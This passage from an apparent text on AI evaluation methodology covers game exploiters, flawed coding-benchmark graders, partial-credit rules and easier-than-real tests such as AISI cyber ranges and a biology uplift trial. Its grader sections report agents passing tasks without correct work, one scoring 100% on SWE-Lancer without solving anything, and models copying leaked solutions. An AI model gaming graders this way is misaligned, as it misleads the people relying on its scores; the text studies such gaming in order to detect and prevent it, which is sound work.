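Language models now compete in games too, and their results also depend on the pool of opponents. Angliss and colleagues included a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, among their Pokémon players. It won 62 of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random and 9 of 100 against a simple scripted player. Its score depends on formatting as well as skill, because the test replaced any misformatted answer with a random move. Angliss and colleagues describe this agent as a basic starting point, so its results show little about what a better-designed one could do.

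In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, opened Game Arena, where language models play one another. OpenAI's o3 won the first chess tournament, beating xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. It also won its opening match 4–0, but its opponent, Kimi K2, forfeited by repeatedly trying to make illegal moves. A forfeit shows that the loser could not follow the rules, but it shows very little about how well the winner plays chess. All eight entrants were language models, so the results ranked them against each other but did not show how any of them would do against a competent human player.

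*LLM CHESS* (2025) uses two kinds of opponent. It ranks more than 50 models by their games against an opponent that chooses random legal moves, which is enough to identify models that can't finish a game properly. The strongest models then play a chess engine at several levels of difficulty, and the results give them Elo ratings that don't depend on which other language models were tested.

In February 2026, Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players bluff about their secret roles. In poker, language models' winnings against each other are a particularly weak guide to how exploitable they are, because the models may share habits that none of them exploits, as the poker programs did. An evaluator could look for such habits by training an opponent to exploit one fixed model, but this may take a very large number of games, each of which costs money.

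### Building a pool

Evaluators should choose opponents to suit the claim they want to support. If the claim is that an agent beats the players on a particular website, they should sample those players in their usual proportions. Gray and colleagues did this with SearchBot, which played 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy site. It scored 26.6%, compared with an average of 14.3% for human players, and ranked 17th of 901. Anonymity mattered because people who know they are playing a program may try different tactics.

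Some opponents should be new to the agent. An agent that trained against every opponent in the test may have learned their habits instead of the game. Keeping a few opponents out of training doesn't help much if they are near copies of the ones left in. A better test keeps out every opponent that shares a style of play, such as defending and counterattacking. The pool of test opponents should also include the expected enemy's style, even if few available opponents can imitate it.

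Human opponents can notice patterns and change their plans, and they sometimes find weaknesses that a training algorithm misses, but this takes time. Strong players told Angliss and colleagues that the Pokémon agent was very good at first, but that they could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. A single game against each of 50 people therefore measures something different from 50 games against one person. Evaluators who want to know whether an agent's success will last should include some long series against the same player and pay the human players for winning.

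Training an exploiter is cheaper than using experts when the agent plays quickly, but it can be very expensive when the agent is slow. SearchBot needed at least a minute per turn, so Gray and colleagues trained their exploiter against a faster, weaker program that imitated it. The exploiter scored at least 42% against six copies of the imitation. That score probably overstates how well the same method would do against SearchBot itself.

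An exploiter's failure to beat an agent is weak evidence that the agent is safe. In chess, Timbers et al. could exploit an early version of their agent but none of the later ones. They suspected that their exploiter won too few games against the later versions to learn anything. Starting the exploiter from a competent player helps, and Gray et al. and Angliss et al. both did this. Comparing agents also requires using the same exploiter, with the same training budget against each agent.

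The lowest win rate in a pool is useful to report beside the average, but chance tends to make it lower than the agent's true win rate against its hardest opponent. If an agent would beat each of ten opponents 70% of the time and plays 20 games against each, the lowest of its ten observed rates will average about 54%. The evaluator should therefore play a new set of games against the opponent that looks hardest. Likewise, the strongest version of an exploiter should play new games for the final result.

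### Does the worst case matter?

A developer might reply that a trained exploiter is an unrepresentative opponent. The adversaries that beat KataGo lose to amateurs, and their strategy came up too rarely in ordinary play for KataGo to learn a defence. If no real opponent plays that way, KataGo's 97% loss rate against one of these adversaries is weak evidence of how it will perform against real opponents.

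An agent's overall win rate depends on how often opponents use the exploit. An agent that wins 90% of ordinary games and 3% of games against the exploit wins about 89% overall when one opponent in a hundred uses it, and 46.5% when half of them do. Human experts were able to copy the attack on KataGo, so that share can rise quickly once somebody publishes such a method. Gray and colleagues call performance among human players the most important measure, but add that it does not capture how those players might adapt to a program. Enemy pilots also adapt, as North Vietnam's did when they changed tactics in 1967.

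An exploit can also depend on a rule that would not apply in real use. In Go, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that won by exploiting how their agent judged the end of the game. Human players would have removed the stones that could not escape capture and awarded the game to the agent, but most computer versions of Go don't do this. The exploit revealed a fault in the agent under computer rules, but it was poor evidence of how the agent would do against people.

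Exploitability can also hide large differences in skill. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives an example from chess, in which a strong player who loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a player who always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs. In their Go experiments, finding a winning strategy took much longer when the agent under attack had more time to search. The attack that made KataGo pass too early needed only 0.13% of KataGo's training budget, so an opponent with modest resources could have found it.

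An opponent's access to the agent also matters. Most of these exploiters trained for many thousands of games against a copy of the agent, and some could look up how it would respond in any position. Anyone can download KataGo and do the same. If an air force keeps its agent secret and changes it often, an enemy has far fewer chances to practice against it, so results against plausible enemy tactics deserve more weight. If the enemy captures a copy, the exploiter's win rate becomes a much better guide to how the agent will perform against that enemy.

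## Graders and partial credit that check only part of the task

The rules of Go determine who wins, so a developer testing a Go program can trust each result. Most useful work has no such rules. Someone who asks an AI agent to repair a program or file an expense claim has to judge whether the result is good enough. Having experts do this for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks would usually take too much time, so its designers use a grader instead, typically a program that checks part of the result and returns a pass or a fail.

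SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, has 500 problems from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). The grader then runs tests hidden from the agent. Some of them failed before the original human repair and should now pass, while others passed all along and should still pass. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. In the real project, a maintainer would read the patch before deciding whether to accept it, and might reject it for a reason that no test covers. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) therefore treats passing the tests as a necessary first step but not a complete basis for judging a patch.

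A grader can make a false pass, by accepting work that the real standard would reject, or a false failure, by rejecting work that the real standard would accept. Write $p$ for the share of a system's work that meets the real standard, $f$ for the share of its bad work that the grader passes, and $r$ for the share of its good work that the grader fails. The score is

$$S = p(1-r) + (1-p)f$$

and the overstatement is

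$$S - p = (1-p)f - pr$$

Suppose a grader passes 30% of bad work and fails 10% of good work. A system that correctly completes 20% of its tasks scores 42%, which is 22 points too high, while one that correctly completes 90% scores 84%, which is 6 points too low. The same grader can therefore score weak systems too high and strong ones too low. The formula treats $f$ and $r$ as fixed, though a better system's bad work may be closer to correct and so pass more often.

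### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that SWE-bench Verified's grader had passed. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). The grader had passed 265 of the patches, and METR used the other 31 to look for patches it had wrongly failed.

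The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They decided whether to merge each patch (accept it into the project) or request changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

Maintainers can disagree even about good work, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted about 68% of these. METR divided every merge rate by this baseline, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected.

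After the adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems and produced a mergeable patch on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. If the tests never fail a good patch, as METR assumed, they passed about 36% of the patches that fell short of the adjusted standard.

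The baseline is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't account for that uncertainty. A 95% Wilson interval for the baseline runs from about 54% to 80%, which would still leave an average gap of 16 to 29 points. The adjustment also compares first drafts with human repairs that had already been through review.

METR grouped the rejections by their main reason:

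- Core functionality: the patch did not fix the reported problem, or the fix had bugs.
- Breaks other code: the patch fixed the problem but damaged something else.
- Code quality: the patch was verbose, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

The types of failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in the patches that passed. Claude Opus 4's merge rate rose little, though many of its failures were now due to poor code quality rather than failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

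Whether a working but badly written patch should count against the score depends on the target capability. Style matters if the target is producing a change that the project can keep, because other people have to maintain the code, but it doesn't matter if the target is only fixing the bug. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, so part of the overstatement remains even if the target is only fixing the bug. When METR instead counted every patch that maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to mergeable, scores still fell by roughly half.

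A grader whose tests check only part of a task can accept incorrect solutions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite work by Yu and colleagues, who found that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks without a correct patch. These false passes made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

METR cautions that its study does not establish a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after a reviewer objects, and better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the bugs were old and the maintainers could not run the project's automatic checks. The maintainers also ignored the usual requirement that a patch include tests, which favoured the agents. The gap ranged from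 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the project and how much from the reviewer.

All five models are now old, and the study is poor evidence of whether the gap has grown or shrunk. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, has commented that fast progress quickly closes even two- to tenfold gaps. He may be right about usefulness, but newer models also score higher on the tests, so scores could keep overstating the merge rate.

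Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that judges code by whether it would be merged. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grader combines hidden tests with a maintainer's list of criteria, which covers style and the project's conventions as well as correct behaviour. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in the results. The list is also a substitute for the maintainer's decision, and its value depends on how often the two agree.

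### Tests that reject correct work

METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a larger search for such false failures, covering 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

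They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One problem is to make a program read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for work that wasn't in the description. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

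OpenAI chose problems that its model tended to fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had estimated that 5–10% of problems were invalid, after inspecting 40 that none of the five leading systems could solve. METR's one in 27 is also compatible with OpenAI's figure, because it covers only correct patches, and a weak model's patch can be wrong even where the tests are unfair.

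Because 16% of the problems are faulty, a system that solved only the others would score about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so most of the remaining failures could have come from the tests. A model could still score above 84%, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. A narrow test can therefore lower scores in general while favoring models that have seen the answer.

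In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the cases unsolvable.

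Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their low-coverage tests let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. It may help explain how models reached 80.3% on the benchmark, since no model could exceed 66% if every task on the engineers' list were impossible. Leaked solutions are another possible reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

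False failures are also common in tests of agents that operate websites and desktop software. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong (95% interval 10% to 22%). In 10.7% of cases the grader had rejected a good result, and in 4.7% the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery data. Correcting such errors would raise a score of 20% by about 12 points and a score of 80% by about 3.

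The rate of false failures varied with the grader. WebArena, which compares answers and web addresses with stored ones, wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs, while WorkArena, which checks specific database records, had no detected errors in 24. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so they could not find false passes. Zhu and colleagues found false passes in WebArena, where faulty text matching overstated agents' performance by 5.2%. WebArena evidently makes both kinds of error, so the net effect cannot be calculated from an audit of only one kind.

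### Four ways to give credit

A grader that checks several criteria also needs a credit rule to combine them. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the work meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. A rubric, or list of criteria, gives partial credit of

$$\sum_i w_i c_i$$

which is a plain average if the weights are equal. All-or-nothing credit is the product $\prod_i c_i$, which is 1 only if the work meets every criterion. A rule with hurdles lies in between. If $H$ is the set of essential criteria, the credit is

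$$\Big(\prod_{i \in H} c_i\Big)\sum_i w_i c_i$$

so a failure on any essential criterion cancels the rest. The Army's assessment matrix works in a similar way, by capping a unit's rating until it has met the required conditions.

Suppose three agents file expense claims, and each claim is graded on ten criteria. On every claim, Agent A's only mistake is a small formatting error, and Agent B's only mistake is a wrong amount. Agent C completes half of its claims perfectly but meets only four minor criteria on the others. The weighted rubric gives 40% to the amount, 4% to the formatting and 7% to each of the other eight criteria. The hurdle rule weights all ten equally but treats the amount as essential.

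| Credit rule | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Weighted rubric | 96% | 60% | 64% |
| All-or-nothing | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Hurdle on the amount | 90% | 0% | 50% |

The plain average gives A and B the same score, though an accountant would much prefer A. All-or-nothing credit also gives them the same score, and ranks C above both. An agent that meets nine of ten criteria on every task scores 90% under the plain average and 0% under all-or-nothing credit.

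### Half the credit, a fifth of the tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing a reimbursement claim from scattered receipts and emails. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The grader checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The paper reports both binary and partial accuracy. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tested another agent on the benchmark, defines binary accuracy as the share of tasks with a final score of 1 and partial accuracy as the average score over all 108 tasks.

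The last column of this table, the average credit on unfinished tasks, is calculated from the other two as $(P-C)/(1-C)$, where $C$ is the completion rate and $P$ is the partial score.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
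| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit but completes fewer tasks, so their order depends on the scoring rule. (The top three models could take several actions per step, and the other two only one.) Comparing completed tasks on one benchmark with partial credit on another can be more misleading. Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of tasks on a checked version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. Its partial-credit score on the new benchmark is 29 points lower than that, but its completion rate there is 63 points lower.

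Partial scores also depend on how designers divide a task. Adding five checkpoints for opening the right programs would raise every agent's score, even though no agent did more useful work. Completion rates fall as the number of checkpoints grows, because an agent must pass all of them. An agent that passed each checkpoint 95% of the time, independently, would complete 60% of tasks with ten checkpoints and 25% of tasks with 27. In *OSWorld 2.0*, completion falls to zero on tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes. If longer tasks have more checkpoints, some of that decline would occur even if agents passed each one as reliably as on short tasks.

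AA-Briefcase has an even larger gap between partial and complete success. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 office tasks from four multi-week projects, in which models work from thousands of emails, messages and documents. At launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half the criteria.

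The headline figure for AA-Briefcase is an Elo rating that combines the share of criteria met with comparisons between models' work, one for analysis and one for presentation. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a later version, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 1811. A buyer can conclude that its work compares well with other models', but she can't tell how often she could use that work without corrections. Polished presentation can also offset factual errors, depending on how much weight each part gets.

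### Choosing between partial credit and hurdles

Partial credit is most useful when systems are weak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about nine of the 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks and MiniMax M3 about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their partial scores differ by 19 points, which is roughly three standard errors even if scores vary as much as possible between tasks. A developer who saw only the completion rates might conclude the two were about equally good, or miss real progress between two versions of her own agent.

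Partial credit is also less sensitive to mistakes by the grader. Suppose each of 27 checks wrongly fails good work 2% of the time, and the errors are independent. Perfect work then loses 2% of its partial credit on average, but has a 42% chance of failing under an all-or-nothing rule. Long lists of criteria therefore need very accurate checks before anyone can interpret a low completion rate. The 3% completion rate on AA-Briefcase may reflect strict or mistaken criteria as well as poor work.

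The case for hurdles, checks that a submission must pass to earn any credit, is that some faults make the rest of the work worthless. An expense claim with the wrong amount is useless even if everything else on it is correct, and the employee may not discover the error until the company rejects the claim. The value of a partly finished job depends on how much work it takes to find and fix its faults. Partial credit is a fair estimate of the labour saved when a fault is obvious and takes a minute to fix, but no labour is saved if someone has to repeat the whole job to find the error.

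Some benchmarks already use hurdles for this reason. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, a document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, an important claim that the model made up. AutomationBench-AA measures the share of objectives that an agent completes without breaking its safety rules. These hurdles are easier to defend than a rule that makes every criterion essential, because a lawyer can explain why an invented precedent ruins a brief and a misplaced heading does not.

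A sensible benchmark fails any attempt with a fault that a user could not tolerate, and reports the completion rate beside the partial score. The completion rate is needed to support a claim that an agent can do a job without supervision, but partial credit is usually enough to show that one version is better than the last.

### Checking the grader

Zhu and colleagues drew on such problems to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It requires task validity, meaning that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the target capability, and outcome validity, meaning that the grader returns a pass if and only if the agent has succeeded. When they applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

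An easy way to test a grader is to run an agent that does nothing. In τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent serves customers, and some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty responses received credit for these and scored 38%, more than a working agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Subtracting 38 points from every score would not correct for this, because a working agent may pass different tasks. Evaluators can instead report results on possible and impossible requests separately and require a proper refusal for the impossible ones.

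Evaluators should test graders with agents that try to cheat. On SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without resolving any task. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random test inputs missed too many cases. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the tests of a coding benchmark and reports that success rates had been inflated. *OSWorld 2.0* used coding agents to look for loopholes. In one of its examples, the task asks for the shortest walking route, but a grader that checks only the waypoints would accept a driving route.

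Known-good solutions can reveal whether a grader rejects correct work, since a grader that fails one of them must be wrong. This check is weaker if the solution and the tests have the same author. Every original human repair in SWE-bench Verified passes the tests, even those that require a function name the task description doesn't mention, because the tests came with that repair. A better check is to have someone else solve the task from the description alone. For *OSWorld 2.0*, two people who had not written the task completed it from start to finish.

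The agent under test must not be able to influence its own grade. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which applies the checklist to its own benchmark, keeps the test data away from that agent and has a separate agent compute the score with the standard program. Another agent reads the record of each run for signs of cheating, and people checked its judgements. The paper's main stated limitation is that no human researchers attempted the tasks for comparison.

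Language models that act as graders need similar checks against human judgment. *OSWorld 2.0* uses them for 11.5% of the total score and tested each one on correct results and on wrong ones that looked similar. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 report no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers by hand, so this is not an estimate for the whole field. He also argues that reliability is undefined for a grader that applies one fixed rule, because there is no second grader to compare it with. Such a grader always gives the same verdict on the same work, but that verdict may be wrong. Evaluators can measure how often this happens by asking experts to review a sample.

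Experts should review both passes and failures. If they confirm a share $a$ of the passes and overturn a share $b$ of the failures, the corrected success rate is

$$\hat{p} = Sa + (1-S)b$$

Suppose an agent scores 80%, and experts confirm 70% of a sample of its passes and overturn 15% of a sample of its failures. Its estimated true success rate is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 59%. If the experts reviewed 100 passes and 50 failures, the 95% margin of error is about 7 or 8 points either way. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the passes, so for an agent with a high score, reviewing more passes would help most.

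## Tests run under easier conditions than the real task

Even when the grading is perfect, a score can mislead if the test was easier than the real task. Practice dogfights without surprise attacks have this problem. In tests of AI systems, the missing difficulty often comes from other people, such as a security team that responds to an attack or a patient who leaves out a symptom.

### An attack on an undefended network

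The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures hacking ability partly with capture-the-flag challenges. In each one, a model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete a year earlier.

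These challenges test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

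A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10.

The steps on these ranges are realistic, but AISI lists several ways the networks are easier to attack than real ones. The test networks have no active defenders and lack defensive software that real networks often have. A model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. It also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain.

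Defenders could make a large difference because an attacker has to avoid them at every step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. A model that always finished the undefended range would then finish about 19% of its attempts (0.95³²). With a 1% chance per step, it would finish about 72%. The real effect is hard to predict, because a model that knew about the defenders might act more quietly or take fewer steps, which it has no reason to do on the undefended range.

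AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it has access to the network. It says the results don't show whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The range is close to a representative task for this narrow claim, since many small companies have nobody watching for intruders.

### A harder network

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on a cyber range with stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI had spent five months building it and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra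 in all 11 that were not cut short by an infrastructure fault.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Yet The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that in July it had done better than any other model on The Last Ones, an easier network, and had nearly completed the whole simulation. Anyone who judged its skill against harder networks by that result would have badly overestimated it.

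Zero Energy is still easier than some real networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats:

- The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and nobody to respond to an incident.
- AISI had switched off one of the Windows security features because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, so they skipped the work of breaking in.
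- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.

In other respects the range may be harder than the real task. It had no real users to make mistakes and none of the neglected old systems that real organisations accumulate. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised on the design, notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many companies' real networks. A perfect record on Zero Energy could therefore overstate a model's chances against a bank with a good security team and understate them against a firm with lax security.

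Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by using real systems. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the security company Irregular whose targets are real phones, databases and networks with their defences left on and no planted weaknesses. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how hard a target is, so Irregular has to estimate the difficulty and then check the estimate against the results. Real systems also change with every update, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same versions.

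### Biology on paper and at the bench

Language models do very well on written tests of biology. In December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. This worries governments because some of the same skills could help someone make a dangerous virus.

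Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the claim about laboratory work directly. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

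Four people in the language-model group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

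Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In one of the core tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

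The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

The gap between written test results and laboratory results has several likely causes. Experts write the questions in benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test, using technical terms that a novice would not know, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and their users requested the right ones no more often than the internet group did. Some skills are also hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

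The trial itself only partly matches the danger it addresses. The researchers made it easier than the real task by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. But participants could not ask anyone for help or study at home, and they had only 39 four-hour sessions, which made it harder. The models also date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

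### Medical advice with and without the patient

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) separates a model's medical knowledge from the help its users get from it. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden and severe headache. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

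The researchers also gave the full scenarios straight to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The models' own score is at least 60 points too high as a measure of how well the public would identify conditions with their help. People who used the models did no better than the control group at choosing an action and were worse at naming a relevant condition.

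Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many people who received a correct suggestion did not include it in their final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and about a third of these were correct. Users were not much better than chance at choosing among them.

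Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% but its users' success rate was below 20%.

Simulated patients were hardly more informative than exams, although a conversation with one looks much more like the real task. Their success in naming conditions was unrelated to real people's success. Their choices also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action in all ten attempts or in none.

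The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing symptoms. The participants also only imagined being ill, without the pain or fear that might change how a sick person describes an illness. If the target is advising doctors, who can give a model a complete case, the score models get on their own may be a better guide. That is uncertain, though, because Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

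### What a failure rules out

Easier conditions make a pass less informative, but they can make a failure more so. Suppose that nobody can do the real task $H$ without being able to do the easier task $E$. The chance of succeeding at both is then simply the chance of succeeding at $H$:

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) \le P(E)$$

A model that takes over an undefended network in 2% of its attempts will succeed in at most 2% when the same network has defenders, but a model that succeeds in 90% without defenders could succeed in anywhere from zero to 90% with them. The earlier argument about likelihood ratios, in which a loss to a squadron mate outweighed several wins, describes a milder form of this asymmetry.

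Developers can use easier conditions to rule out a danger without testing the dangerous act itself. They test something the act requires, such as basic knowledge of virology, after switching off the model's safeguards, giving it good tools and leaving out any defenders. If the model still fails, they have good reason to think it could not carry out the real act. Leaving out defenders is a fault in a test of proficiency, but here it makes a failure stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability.

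A few failed runs don't show that a model can't do a task. If a model fails all ten of its attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%. Failing all of a hundred attempts lowers the limit to about 3%. Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can often try again. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing ten in a row, but someone who could make 50 attempts without being caught would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

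The easier task also has to be necessary for the real one. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, whose final target is industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to cross first. As AISI points out, this does not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An attacker who already had access to the equipment would not need to cross that network.

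The test also has to be easier in every important respect. The biology trial does not meet this requirement, because its participants had less time and less help than a determined person might find. Its low completion rate is weaker evidence of safety than if every difference had favoured the participants.

### Acting on a pass

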